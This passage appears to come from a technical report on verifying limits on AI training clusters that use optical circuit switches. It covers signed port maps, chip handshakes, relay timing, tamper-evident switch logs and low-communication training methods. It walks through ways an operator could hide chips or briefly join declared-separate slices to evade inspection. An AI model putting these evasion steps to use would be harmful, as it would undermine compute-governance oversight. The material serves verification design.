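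The port maps would reveal the eight racks missing from the reports. Each switch would list 64 connections, but the reports would account for only 56. Across 48 switches, that leaves 384 connections with no reports from either end. The verifier could look up their ports in the cabling table and go to the eight racks. This works only if the port maps are complete and true, so the security of the switch controllers matters.

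The table shows what each kind of evidence would catch. "Port maps" here includes the cabling table that links ports to chips.

| Situation | Chip reports alone | Port maps alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B have the declared link and both report | link confirmed | ports confirmed, chips assumed | link, ports and chips confirmed |
| A reports a working link, but B stays silent | far end unidentified | silence goes unnoticed | silent chip traced to its port |
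| A and B are connected, and both stay silent | missed | connection visible, chips assumed | unexplained connection found |
| Someone has swapped two fibres outside the switch | actual neighbours named | missed | mismatch found |
| A and B stay silent, and the port map omits their connection | missed | missed | missed |
| A and B stay silent and share a fibre that bypasses the switches | missed | missed | missed |

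To catch the last two, the verifier would need other evidence, such as its own sensors or a physical inspection of the fibres.

The chips' reports can show completeness in one special case, where every link stays inside the slice. In an 8×8×8 torus, each of the 512 chips uses all six of its links to reach other chips in the slice. If the chips sign reports for all 1,536 links, none of them has an ICI link left for an undeclared neighbour. The verifier would have to trust the chips' firmware and confirm that each chip has only six links. A customer who wanted to know that its own slice was isolated could learn a lot from these reports alone. A regulator would also need the port maps, because the reports don't cover other chips in the building.

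A chip may be silent even if the operator isn't hiding it. Machines fail, a pod often has idle cubes, and a switch may keep a finished job's connections until a new job needs the ports. A verifier could handle these cases by requiring every chip behind a connected port to answer, even when idle, and requiring the operator to disconnect the port of any chip that can't. The operator loses nothing by disconnecting a broken chip, but would have to break the rule or falsify the port map to use a silent chip in a large slice.

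### Relays

A signed handshake shows that two chips, A and B, exchanged messages, but it doesn't rule out a device between them. An operator could insert one that forwards every message unchanged, and both signatures would still be valid because they come from the real chips. If the device were a packet switch, it could connect A to B during the check and later send some of A's packets to an undeclared chip.

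Such a device would have to handle the ICI's proprietary protocol, so most operators would find it difficult to build. Google would be better placed to build one.

Timing offers a way to detect it, because a packet switch adds far more delay than the 5 nanoseconds that light needs for each metre of fibre. If A sends a message and B answers at once, the round trip in nanoseconds takes:

T = 2 × (5L + d) + p

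Here L is the length of the fibre in metres, d is the delay a relay adds in each direction, and p is the time B needs to answer. With 100 metres of fibre and an assumed 200 nanoseconds for p, the round trip takes 1,200 nanoseconds. A relay that adds 100 nanoseconds each way raises this to 1,400 nanoseconds, as would another 20 metres of fibre. The verifier can therefore detect the relay if it knows the fibre's length to within a few metres, but not if its records could be wrong by 20 metres.

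Signing takes far longer than the light's journey, so the timed messages can't include signatures. Stefan Brands and David Chaum solved this problem in 1993 with a method called distance bounding. The two devices agree on secret values in advance. One sends a random bit, and the other immediately returns a bit that depends on that bit and a secret value. After many rounds, they sign a record of all the bits. A relay can't send an answer early without guessing it. With 40 single-bit rounds, it would guess every answer correctly about once in a trillion attempts.

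The method can be very precise. In 2010, Kasper Rasmussen and Srdjan Čapkun built a radio device that replied in less than a nanosecond, so a dishonest device could appear at most about 15 centimetres closer than it was. An ICI link would probably be less precise, because its electronics process the signal before the chip can answer, but it wouldn't need that precision. A 20-nanosecond variation in B's reply time would be equivalent to only 2 metres of fibre, while a packet switch that added 50 nanoseconds each way would be equivalent to 10 metres.

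In TPU v4, libtpunet already sizes each link's buffers in proportion to the link's round-trip time, since a chip sending 50 gigabytes per second can transmit 50 kB in the microsecond that light takes to cross 100 metres of fibre and return. Sizing a buffer needs much less precision than finding a relay, so the existing measurements may not be precise enough to find one.

The lengths are only slightly harder to record when connections change. During the inspection, the verifier could measure each fibre between a cube and its switch and store the 6,144 lengths. The expected length of any of the 196,608 connections that the wiring allows would then be the sum of two of these lengths, plus the short path through the switch.

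The operator could try to save time elsewhere on the route by removing a coil of spare fibre or replacing ordinary fibre with the hollow-core type, which carries light mostly through air. Light takes about 3.3 nanoseconds per metre in free space, according to Urata and colleagues, so hollow-core fibre could save up to 170 nanoseconds over 100 metres, enough to hide a relay that adds 100 nanoseconds. The verifier would therefore need seals or reflectometry to show that the fibre hadn't changed.

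An unexpectedly long delay shows that something about the declared link is wrong, but an expected delay doesn't prove that the link is direct. Timing is therefore better for disproving a claim than for proving one. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* uses location evidence similarly, to reject claimed locations that don't fit it.

A second optical switch would be very hard to detect with this test, because the only delay it adds is the travel time of light. With 2 metres of extra fibre and about a metre inside the switch, the delay would be roughly 13 nanoseconds each way, which would make the fibre appear less than 3 metres longer. The switch could connect A to B during the handshake and then connect A to chip C instead a minute later.

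The chips could still detect the change, because moving the light interrupts the link. In TPU v4, when one end of an active link goes down, the hardware also brings down the other end. If the chips' firmware required a new signed handshake after every interruption, A would have to identify C before they could exchange data. An optical switch couldn't avoid triggering this handshake, because it can't keep the old link up while redirecting the light. A packet switch could, because it can maintain a working link to A while changing where A's data goes.

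Encryption would be a stronger defence against packet switches. A and B could use the handshake to agree on a secret key and encrypt everything sent over the link. A relay could still delay or discard the data, but it couldn't read it or introduce a chip without the key. The verifier would no longer need precise fibre lengths for this purpose, but it would need to trust the chips' firmware not to share the key. Each TPU v4 chip would have to encrypt up to 300 gigabytes per second in each direction across its six links, which would almost certainly require dedicated hardware.

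## Recording a topology that changes thousands of times a day

Signed port maps and chip handshakes give a verifier the topology at one moment, but the topology of a TPU v4 pod changes often. Zu and colleagues report many tens of thousands of changes a day. If the total is 50,000, the figure used in the examples below, each of the 48 switches makes a change every 83 seconds on average. The changes actually come in bursts, because a new job usually needs several connections on every switch at once.

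Most of the changes probably come from new jobs. Users submit thousands of training jobs to Google's TPU v4 pods every day. Hardware failures cause fewer changes. On an average day, 0.08% of a pod's machines, 0.005% of its ICI cables and 0.04% of its optical switches fail, which works out to about one failure per pod per day. Even if that failure forced a job on 3,072 chips to remake all 2,304 of its optical connections, it would account for only a small part of the total. Planned maintenance also adds changes by moving jobs.

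These figures describe TPU v4 and date from 2024, so the rate may be different now. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2026) shows that jobs using an "extra-large" number of chips took up a growing share of Google's internal work over one year. Larger jobs could mean fewer changes if they also run longer. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes an Ironwood pod running four jobs of 2,048 chips each, with 16 spare cubes. If those jobs ran for weeks, the switches might change only after failures and during maintenance.

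### Why a check of the present can fail

An operator with an undeclared slice could respond to a check as follows:

1. The verifier sends a nonce to all 48 switches.
2. The operator breaks the undeclared connections and restores the declared ones, which takes the mirrors some milliseconds.
3. Each switch measures its mirrors and signs the port map together with the nonce.
4. The operator reconnects the undeclared slice. According to *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, TPU v4 cubes can form a new torus in about ten seconds.

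Every signature is valid and every port map is true, but the verifier has learned nothing about the hour before the check.

A deadline for the reply would help if the operator couldn't restore the declared topology in time. For port maps alone, the deadline would have to be short, because commercial switches need only 10 to 20 milliseconds to move their mirrors. A round trip through fibre to a verifier 1,000 kilometres away takes about 10 milliseconds, so the verifier would need its own device inside the building.

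The verifier could allow more time if it also required signed handshakes from the chips, because the transceivers have to recover the signal after the mirrors move. Teh and colleagues cite a testbed that took 204 milliseconds to change its topology, nearly all of it spent recovering the signal. *Opus* (Ding and Kataria, 2026) reports a much longer delay on GPU servers. Light returned within 200 milliseconds, but the network cards' firmware took another three to six seconds to report a working link. The verifier would have to measure the delay on the operator's own hardware, and better firmware could later shorten it.

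Restoring the declared topology for every check would also delay the operator's hidden job. When a TPU v4 link goes down during a job, libtpunet notifies Borg, which reschedules the job, so the hidden job would have to restart from a checkpoint after each check. If a restart wasted six minutes, hourly checks would use up a tenth of the hidden slice's time. Other systems may recover more easily. Ding and Kataria set their network cards to keep retrying, so that software could go on using the same connections after the switch had changed.

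### How often to check at random

Suppose that the deadline works, so that a check always catches an undeclared connection that exists when it arrives. If checks come at random at an average rate r, a connection that lasts for a time T escapes them all with probability:

P(missed) = exp(−rT)

To see why, divide T into n short intervals. Each contains a check with probability rT/n, so the chance that none contains one is (1 − rT/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−rT) as the intervals get shorter.

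At one check an hour, a six-minute connection has rT = 0.1, and the verifier catches it 9.5% of the time. Thirty such connections have a total rT of 3, and the verifier catches at least one of them 95% of the time. The chance of detection depends only on the total connection time, so an operator gains nothing by splitting a three-hour connection into thirty short ones.

| Total time connected | Chance of detection at one check an hour | Checks per hour for a 95% chance |
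|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.3% | about 1,080 |
| 6 minutes | 9.5% | 30 |
| 3 hours | 95% | 1 |
| 1 day | almost 100% | 1 every 8 hours |

Like the random snapshots discussed earlier, hourly checks therefore suit limits on long training runs much better than separation claims.

The formula assumes that the operator cannot anticipate a check. The verifier should therefore draw the waiting time before each check from an exponential distribution, so that the average remaining wait is always one hour, however long ago the last check took place. Checking once at a random minute of each hour would be too predictable, because after a check at 14:10 the operator would know that it was safe until 15:00.

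The verifier also has to draw these times on its own equipment and send the request to every switch at once. If it checked the switches one after another, the operator could restore each one just before it was checked.

### A history that the operator cannot rewrite

The verifier could have the switches record every change, rather than checking them at intervals. The design below is an inference. It starts with a switch that already has a protected signing key and approved firmware, and adds hash-linking, a common way to make tampering with a log detectable.

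Whenever a connection starts or ends, the switch's controller writes a numbered entry with the time, the two ports and the type of change. It then computes a hash that also covers the previous one, much as measured start-up does for programs:

h(n) = H(h(n−1), e(n))

Here e(n) is the content of entry n, and H is again the hash function. The next entry contains h(n), so changing one digit in entry 500 changes its hash and the hash of every later entry. The switch signs the latest hash and sends it to the verifier once a minute, even if nothing has changed.

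Once the verifier holds the hash of entry 500, the operator can't alter, remove or reorder any of the first 500 entries, or insert new ones among them, without detection. A signature alone would not provide this protection, because an operator who got hold of the key could sign a new history. If the switch sends the verifier a hash every minute, that operator could rewrite only about the last minute of entries undetected. If the switch sends hashes to two verifiers and they receive different ones for the same entry number, the two signed hashes prove that someone has tampered with the history.

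The verifier doesn't have to trust the switch's clock either. It can reply to each hash with a new nonce, which the controller includes in the next entry. That entry must have been written after the nonce was issued and before the next hash arrived, so the verifier can date each change to within about a minute.

Hash-linking protects entries only after the controller has written them. Whether they are true and complete depends on the firmware, calibration table and seals. The controller should therefore record both the commands it receives and the mirror movements its cameras measure.

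The amount of data is small. A day's 50,000 entries, at 100 bytes each, take up 5 MB. An entry's number, time, ports and previous hash need a little over 50 bytes, which leaves room for a job label. If Google counts a broken connection and its replacement as one change, recording them separately would double this to 10 MB. The signed hashes could take up more space than the 5 MB of entries, since 48 switches each sending 100 bytes a minute produce 6.9 MB a day.

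### What a gap means

If hashes stop arriving for ten minutes and then resume with every entry number in sequence, the link to the verifier probably failed while the controller kept recording. The history is complete, but an operator who held the key would have had ten minutes to alter the latest entries instead of one.

While a controller isn't running, nothing records what the mirrors do, so the verifier has to assume that the switch could have made any connection the wiring allows. The cause is usually innocent, such as a software update or a crash. To make restarts visible, a protected chip should store the latest hash and count the restarts. The first entry after a restart would include both, along with the full port map. If technicians replace the processor board, the new board has a different key, so the verifier has to register it and begin a new history.

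Urata and colleagues report that technicians can replace Palomar's power supplies and fans while the switch keeps working, but that the mirrors lose their positions when someone replaces a high-voltage driver board. The controller could keep recording during a board replacement, so the history would show a burst of broken connections and then the same connections restored. The operator could explain the burst with a repair record. If the whole switch lost power, the recording would stop and the connections would break, because the mirrors need power to hold their positions.

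At the failure rate that Zu and colleagues report, a verifier should expect a pod to lose a switch about once every 52 days. Planned work causes further interruptions, and Google once upgraded switch parts across its entire fleet. Even so, a switch that stopped recording every night would be far outside the normal range.

If one switch stops recording, the records from the other 15 in its dimension would still show an undeclared slice. The operator could use the gap only to make a few stray links through that switch, which matters mainly for separation claims. Simultaneous gaps on all 48 switches would be far more serious.

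After a gap, a strict verifier could keep a switch out of use until the switch had supplied a new port map and passed its firmware check. TPU v4 pods can work with one switch missing, because 95% of training jobs allow routes that avoid it. Zu and colleagues tested nine workloads under these conditions and found that training steps took 0.5% to 8.6% longer. The rule would therefore slow some jobs for a while without shutting down the pod.

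### Matching connections to jobs

To find undeclared slices, the verifier compares the history with the operator's list of jobs. For each job, the operator declares the cubes, their arrangement, and the start and end times. An 8×8×8 slice, for example, should account for exactly 384 connections. The number for any torus follows from its cubes, because each cube has one "out" link on every switch and that link joins exactly one "in" link:

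connections = 48 × number of cubes

The number of connections isn't enough to identify a slice. Two separate 8×8×8 slices have 768 connections in total, and so does a single 8×8×16 slice with twice as many chips per job. The two layouts differ in the 16 switches for the long dimension, where half of the connections (128 of the 768) lead to a different cube. The verifier therefore has to work out which ports each job should use, as the Pod Manager does, and compare them one by one.

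Counting new entries doesn't work either, because the Pod Manager changes only what it has to. A second 512-chip job on the same cubes in the same arrangement would add no entries. The verifier should use the history to reconstruct the port map at the start of each job, find the job's 384 connections in it, and confirm that none of them changed before the job ended. Jobs smaller than a cube don't need this check.

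Any connection still unmatched at the end needs an explanation, but many will have an ordinary one:

| Unmatched connection | Likely cause | What the operator can show |
|---|---|---|
| Joins cubes whose job has ended | No later job has needed the ports | The end time of the old job |
| Joins cubes on which no job ever started | A cube failed its health check | Borg's record of the failure |
| Uses a spare port | A link test or repair | The repair record and seal log |
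| Adds a new cube to a slice | The cube replaces a faulty one | The failure report |

Substitutions may become more common. *Gemini* reports that Google kept a few standby cubes in each pod while training its largest model. Zu and colleagues planned to bring a standby into a running job without restarting the job from a checkpoint. Replacing one cube in a large torus this way would add 96 connections, two on each switch, while the job was running.

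The first row of the table does not show the biggest problem. After a job ends, its slice may stay fully connected, and the operator could run an undeclared job on it without moving any mirrors. The history would look the same as if the chips were idle. The verifier could require the operator to break the connections within a few minutes of the job's end, or else count the slice as in use for as long as the connections remain. The second option is simpler, but it overstates how much work the pod did.

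The operator also has to declare each job before making its connections, or it could invent a job later to explain them. The job label in each entry can enforce this if it contains a hash of the declaration, because the operator can't compute that hash until it has written the declaration.

### What the history reveals

A full history shows when each multi-cube job started, how large it was, how long it ran and how often it had to move. A slice's shape can also hint at the kind of job running on it. Jouppi and colleagues suggest that a job that passes data through a pipeline of chips might use a long 4×4×32 slice, and Zu and colleagues observed that many recommendation models use a twisted torus. From a few months of history, a competitor could probably tell when Google started its largest training runs. Google has published much less detail. Jouppi and colleagues gave the percentage of slices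 of each shape on a single day, and Wongpanich and colleagues grouped jobs into broad size classes.

The operator can keep most of this private by storing the entries itself while the switch sends the verifier only their hashes. Later, the verifier chooses random moments, and the operator reveals the port maps for them. The verifier can confirm that these maps belong to the history if the switch also arranges its entries in a hash tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. Proving that one entry belongs to a set of 50,000 takes 16 hashes, or 512 bytes, and doesn't reveal the other entries.

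Checking past moments also solves the timing problem of live checks. The verifier chooses a moment after the switch has recorded it, so the operator cannot restore the declared topology first. The formula for random checks still applies, but the verifier can check much more often because nobody has to answer within milliseconds. At 30 moments an hour, it would receive 720 port maps a day, about 1.7 MB of data. Each extra port map reveals a little more about the operator's business.

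If entries were hashed on their own, a verifier could easily guess the entry behind a hash. A Palomar switch can make only 18,496 different connections. If the verifier knew in which minute an entry fell and the switch recorded times to the millisecond, there would be about 1.1 billion combinations of connection and time. A modern graphics card could try them all in a few seconds at most. Each entry therefore needs to be hashed with a secret random number, which the operator reveals only along with the entry.

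Checking random moments can miss a brief connection, so proving that none existed requires examining every entry. The two sides could install a program on an attested computer in the operator's building. The program would read the whole history and release only a conclusion, such as "no slice exceeded 1,024 chips". Both sides would need to inspect the program first. A zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the data behind it, might eventually replace the computer, but that would need separate development and testing.

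### Switches that change during a job

Matching connections to jobs is fairly simple in TPU v4 because the topology stays fixed while a job runs. Jouppi and colleagues point out that a fixed topology is not a fundamental limitation of the switches. Several research groups have since built or simulated systems, mostly for GPUs, that change the connections during training.

Ding and Kataria's Opus shows why this is attractive. Large training jobs divide the work in several ways at once. GPUs may hold copies of the same model and exchange results in a ring, while passing data to the GPUs that hold the next layers. Each pattern needs different neighbours, and a GPU doesn't have enough optical ports for all of them. But the patterns mostly occur at different times, so Opus reconfigures the switch between them and gives each one the full bandwidth. They tested it with eight GPUs and a Polatis switch,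 which changed its connections four times in every training step. In larger tests and simulations, with switching delays of up to 100 milliseconds, training steps took at most 6.7% longer than with packet switches, while the network used less than a twentieth of the power.

Suppose that a training step in such a job takes ten seconds and each of the four changes affects 64 connections on a switch. To keep a complete history, the switch would write about 2.2 million entries a day, or 221 MB, compared with roughly 1,000 for a TPU v4 switch. A verifier could store that much data, but most of it would repeat the same few port maps.

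It would make more sense to attest the permitted schedule:

1. Before the job starts, the operator submits every port map that the job may use, and the verifier checks each one against the rule.
2. The switch records a hash of this list when the job begins.
3. During the job, the controller records only departures from the list.
4. The switch records the end of the job.

A job that kept to its list would add two entries per switch, however often the mirrors moved. But the verifier would rely more on the controller's firmware, because it would no longer receive the individual changes.

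Opus seems well suited to this. Its software describes the topology with a number that has one digit per pipeline stage, and each digit shows which communication pattern that stage is using. With three stages and three patterns, there are at most 27 such numbers. The operator could list the corresponding port maps in advance, although Opus establishes their order only by recording the first few training steps. The list would also need to include the fallback Opus uses after a persistent fault, which joins all of a job's GPUs into one large ring.

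Troch, Lahmer and colleagues (2026), in *Flux*, go further and calculate the schedule before training begins. Their method uses the order of computation and communication within a training step to decide when each switch should change. It produces a timed sequence of states for every switch, which is very close to what an operator would submit to a verifier. So far they have tested it only in simulations of eight GPUs and two switches. Real training steps vary in length, so a verifier should probably check the order of the states rather than their exact times.

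A fixed rotation would be even easier to attest and would reveal nothing about the workload, because the switch would step through the same connections whatever the job needed. However, Troch and colleagues found that their schedules could make training steps more than ten times faster than periodic schedules like this would, so operators have a strong reason to avoid rotation. A rotation that eventually connects every pair of machines would also rule out any separation claim.

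The verifier has to consider the permitted states together as well as one at a time. *RADICAL* (2026) describes a small testbed in which four GPUs can form pairs in three ways. Some experiments alternate between two of them:

- GPU 1 with GPU 2, and GPU 3 with GPU 4.
- GPU 1 with GPU 4, and GPU 2 with GPU 3.

Each state would comply with a limit of two GPUs connected at once, but data could still go from GPU 1 through GPU 2 to GPU 3 as the states alternate. To check a separation claim, the verifier would therefore have to examine every connection on the list.

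Some jobs can't provide a useful list in advance. Mixture-of-experts models send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the model, called experts, and the choice depends on the text. *MixNet* (Liao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this traffic on 128 GPUs and found that it varied considerably from one training step to the next but stayed within small groups of GPUs. The MixNet system gives each group its own optical switch and calculates new connections during training, with more links for the pairs that exchange the most data. The paper describes a 32-GPU prototype and simulations of larger clusters, in which an optical switch had to connect at most 64 GPUs.

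The verifier could attest the program that chooses the connections, but the program's choices depend on traffic measurements from the operator's own servers. It is simpler to attest which GPUs are wired to the optical switch, because the switch can connect only those GPUs, whatever the program chooses. An inspector can confirm this from the cabling, and the switch need not record each change unless the rule concerns connections within that group of GPUs. In MixNet, though, this would not limit the size of a training job, because every server also connects to an ordinary packet-switched network that joins the groups.

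## Checking whether a cluster has been hidden or split

An operator could try to evade a limit on AI clusters by hiding chips from the verifier, or by declaring every chip but presenting one large cluster as several small ones. These two methods call for different checks. Optical switches can join and separate chips within seconds while the cabling stays the same, which helps an operator much more with splitting a cluster than with hiding chips.

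### Hiding chips

Fixed cables join the 1,024 chips of a TPU v3 pod in a single grid, so an inspector who starts at one chip and follows the cables will eventually reach all the others. Zu and colleagues mention a larger version that combined four of these pods into one mesh, but an inspector could have seen the extra cables. In an optically switched pod, the cables from each cube lead to a switch, and the inspector can't trace the connection past it by eye. The cubes in a slice can be anywhere in the pod, and a cube that was part of a slice from midnight to six would look idle to an inspector at nine. The switch keeps no record of traffic, so even an accurate port map can't show how much work the cube did.

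The size of an optically switched pod is also less predictable. Jouppi and colleagues report that a TPU v3 system couldn't start work until Google had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and their cables. In TPU v4, each cube goes into service as soon as its own 64 chips and cables are ready. Half-built pods are normal, so a verifier can't treat an empty port as suspicious. An operator could declare 40 cubes, say that the other 24 were still on order, and connect them as they arrived without declaring them.

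Operators can also have a legitimate reason to leave cubes idle. The scheduler needs spares to replace failed machines, so when a pod runs one slice of 3,072 chips, Jouppi and colleagues count the remaining 1,024 as spares. An operator could run an undeclared job on those chips. That would hide the chips' use rather than their existence, and the verifier could look for unexplained connections in the port maps.

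The operator still has to buy, house, power and cool any hidden chips, whatever kind of network joins them. In the example above, the 24 undeclared cubes contain 1,536 chips. At the same workload per chip, they would raise the pod's electricity use by about 60%. The optical equipment uses less than 3% of a pod's power, so choosing it over another network does little to disguise the total. A verifier would use the same purchase records, electricity readings and site visits to look for hidden chips in either case.

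The wiring also makes it hard for the operator to hide cubes. To become a full part of a torus, a cube needs two ports on each of the 48 switches, so the 24 cubes would take up 2,304 ports. An inspector could find them by counting the occupied ports on any one switch, which would have 48 too many. Hidden racks would be harder to find in a packet network, because a rack might need only one or two cables to any switch with a free port, and a large site has far more than 48 switches.

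None of this helps with chips that never connect to a declared pod. If the operator built a second pod in an undeclared building, the first pod's port maps would not show it. Even at declared sites, verification depends on physical access. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of the site's perimeter, of who enters and leaves, and of which devices they touch.

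Optical switching therefore makes chips only slightly easier to hide. It gives the operator better excuses for empty ports and idle cubes, but it removes none of the physical evidence. The verifier should count the chips, compare the count with the electricity use, and check that every occupied port leads to a declared cube. It should repeat the port count whenever the operator adds cubes to an unfinished pod.

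### What optical switching adds to software partitions

Packet networks can also be split without moving a cable. InfiniBand, a type of packet network common in GPU clusters, gives each machine's port a list of partition keys, and two machines can communicate only if they share a key. Ethernet networks can separate machines into virtual networks in much the same way. An administrator can change these settings from a terminal in seconds. A GPU cluster could therefore look like eight small clusters at noon and one large cluster by evening, even if it has no optical switches.

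There seems to be no published comparison for this purpose, so the table is an inference from how each network works.

| | Packet network | Optical circuit switches |
|---|---|---|
| How the operator separates two groups | Changes keys or forwarding rules | Moves mirrors |
| What remains between the groups | Shared switches and cables, with rules that block packets | No light path |
| Partners that one port can have at a time | Many | One |
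| What the verifier has to read | The rules on every switch that both groups can reach | The port maps |
| Record of past traffic | Packet counts, and sometimes a list of which machines communicated | None |

Optical separation, while it lasts, is stronger than separation on a packet network. Two groups on a packet network may send their data through the same switch, and one wrong rule could let packets cross between them. Zu and colleagues explain that each job in a TPU v4 pod has exclusive use of its links. Jouppi and colleagues call this isolation "air gapped".

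Because each port can have only one partner, a secret connection is also more disruptive. When two slices are complete tori, all their optical links are in use, so the operator must break a connection inside each slice before connecting the two. The chips would detect this at once. On a packet network, the operator could add a shared key without breaking any existing connection or interrupting either group's work.

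A packet switch's counters could show that two groups exchanged 2 terabytes on Tuesday, while an optical switch's port map can show only that a path existed between them. But the operator controls the counters too, so the verifier would need to secure them in the same way as port maps.

A cluster is much easier to split with optical switches than with fixed cabling. But optical switches let the operator do little that a packet network doesn't already allow, and they give the verifier somewhat better evidence than a packet network does.

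### Two slices that join for twelve seconds

Suppose a full TPU v4 pod runs two slices of 32 cubes each, and the operator declares them separate. Each slice is a torus of 8×16×16 chips, or 2×4×4 cubes. This layout keeps the arithmetic simple, though Jouppi and colleagues consider it unrealistic for everyday use because it leaves no spare cubes.

Along the short dimension, every ring passes through two cubes. Call the cubes in one ring of the first slice A1 and A2, and those in one ring of the second slice B1 and B2. The operator can merge the two rings as follows:

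1. On one switch, it breaks the connection that leads from A2 back to A1, and the one that leads from B2 back to B1.
2. It joins A2 to B1 and B2 to A1, which makes a single ring through all four cubes.
3. It does the same on the other 15 switches for that dimension.

This takes 2 new connections on each of 16 switches, or 32 in all. Each link carries 50 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in each direction, so the total from the first slice to the second is:

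32 × 50 GB/s = 1.6 TB/s

The same amount can flow back at the same time. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, has 2 TB of weights. These could cross in 2 ÷ 1.6 = 1.25 seconds if the other chips could deliver their share to the 32 links fast enough.

The change leaves few traces. The pod has 3,072 optical connections both before and after. On 16 switches, 2 of the 64 connections are different, and on the other 32 switches nothing has changed. A verifier who happened to sample only those 32 would see two separate slices. An operator with a little more patience could even use a single switch, whose two new connections would carry 100 GB/s and move the weights in 20 seconds. The checks therefore have to cover all 48 switches. (Turning the whole pod into one regular torus would take 512 new connections, but the operator doesn't need that to copy a model.)

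Now suppose that the operator joins the slices for 12 seconds in every 5,000. These intervals are only illustrative. Twelve seconds allows for the ten or so that Google's system needs to form a new torus, plus the transfer, and 5,000 seconds would be 500 training steps of ten seconds each. Over 30 days, the slices would be joined about 518 times, for a total of 1.7 hours. If the verifier checks at random times, once an hour on average, the formula for random checks gives the probability of missing every one:

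exp(−720 × 12 ÷ 5,000) = exp(−1.728) ≈ 18%

A complete connection history would show all 518. The verifier wouldn't have to read all of it, because checking 30 random moments per hour of the history would leave a negligible chance of missing all 518.

Whether an 18% chance of escape is acceptable depends on what happens to an operator that gets caught. Cankaya borrows a model from cryptography in which a cheat wants above all to stay hidden. Such a cheat gives up when the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty for getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. By that standard, an 82% chance of detection could be enough to deter cheating, and an operator that continued for a second month would escape only about 3% of the time. Cankaya also warns that a technical mismatch doesn't show whether the cause was cheating or a malfunction. If the operator can plausibly blame a fault, the threat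 of detection is a much weaker deterrent. Blaming a fault would be hard if the same two connections were wrong on 16 switches at once, but easier if only one switch was involved.

With Google's published software, the trick would also waste computing time, because both slices would have to restart from a checkpoint each time they were joined or separated. If each restart wasted six minutes, two restarts would take up 12 minutes in every 83, or about 14% of the slices' time. An operator determined to cheat could write software that tolerated the changes, as some research systems already do.

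### Training with rare synchronisation

A brief connection every 5,000 seconds is useful only if a model can train with data exchanges that infrequent. When several groups of chips train one model in the usual way, they combine their results after every step, so a slow link becomes the bottleneck. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, an upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mbit/s) would limit the model to about 600 million parameters if each exchange had to finish in less than ten minutes.

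DiLoCo, a method published in 2023 whose name is short for "distributed low-communication", makes the exchanges rarer:

1. Each of M groups starts with the same model weights, θ.
2. Each group trains alone on its own data for H steps and ends with different weights, θₘ.
3. The groups average their changes: Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ − θₘ).
4. A second optimiser uses Δ to update the shared weights. This optimiser has momentum, so it also takes account of the direction of earlier updates.
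5. Every group starts again from the new shared weights.

The groups exchange data once every H steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. Later versions also compress the changes or send them while the next steps run.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what seems to be the largest published run of this kind. Participants, rewarded through a blockchain-based scheme for the computing power they contributed, trained a model of 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text) over ordinary internet connections. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. They trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, at two bits each, which cut the data by a factor of more than 146. With download speeds of at most 500 Mbit/s and upload speeds of at most 110 Mbit/s, an exchange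 took 70 seconds on average, so the GPUs spent 94.5% of the time computing. The figure for INTELLECT-1, a model of 10 billion parameters from 2024, was about 82.1%, even though its participants synchronised only every 100 steps.

The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% against Llama 2's 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues point out that such comparisons aren't fully controlled, because the models' training data and methods differ. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so the result shows that the method works at this size, but not that it could produce a model to match the strongest of 2026.

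A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 4.8 × 10²³ operations for this run. That is about half the ceiling of 10²⁴ in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, and 48 times the draft's threshold for requiring approval. So a run that the treaty would regulate has already taken place without any fast link between its participants.

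Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on TPUs. It divides the chips into groups called learners, which no longer wait for one another. The model is split into 24 fragments, and each learner sends one fragment at every step, so each fragment is synchronised once every 24 steps. A separate program, the syncer, merges the fragments that have arrived and returns the result. This produces a small, steady flow of traffic instead of a burst every hour.

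Douillard and colleagues simulated training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight datacentres, with one-second steps, and calculated the bandwidth needed to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Conventional training needed 198 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), while Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 Gbit/s if it sent four-bit values. They also trained a real 12-billion-parameter model on eight learners spread across the United States, and it ran about as fast as with all the learners in one datacentre. Google DeepMind (2026) adds that this run used links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s and was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation. Douillard and colleagues call the speed comparison "somewhat contrived" because nobody had reserved the bandwidth that a conventional run would need.

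Decoupled DiLoCo lowered quality only slightly. With models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, its average scores on text were within a point of conventional training's, though its averages on images were 0.8 to 2.1 points lower. In tests with a model of 2 billion parameters, results held up when the work was divided among eight learners but fell slightly with 16.

Some doubts remain about the method. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) warned that researchers had mostly compared how well the models predicted text, and had paid little attention to how they performed on practical tasks after fine-tuning. Douillard and colleagues have since fine-tuned their models of 5 billion parameters. The Decoupled DiLoCo model scored higher than the conventional one on a mathematics test (35.4 against 23.8), but lower on a harder version of MMLU (18.6 against 21.4). In *LACCO*, Kopyshevskiy,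 Thérien and colleagues (2026) report that methods that keep training while they communicate can learn less well or let the groups' copies of the model drift apart. They have tested their proposed remedy only on models of up to 0.5 billion parameters and with up to 16 groups.

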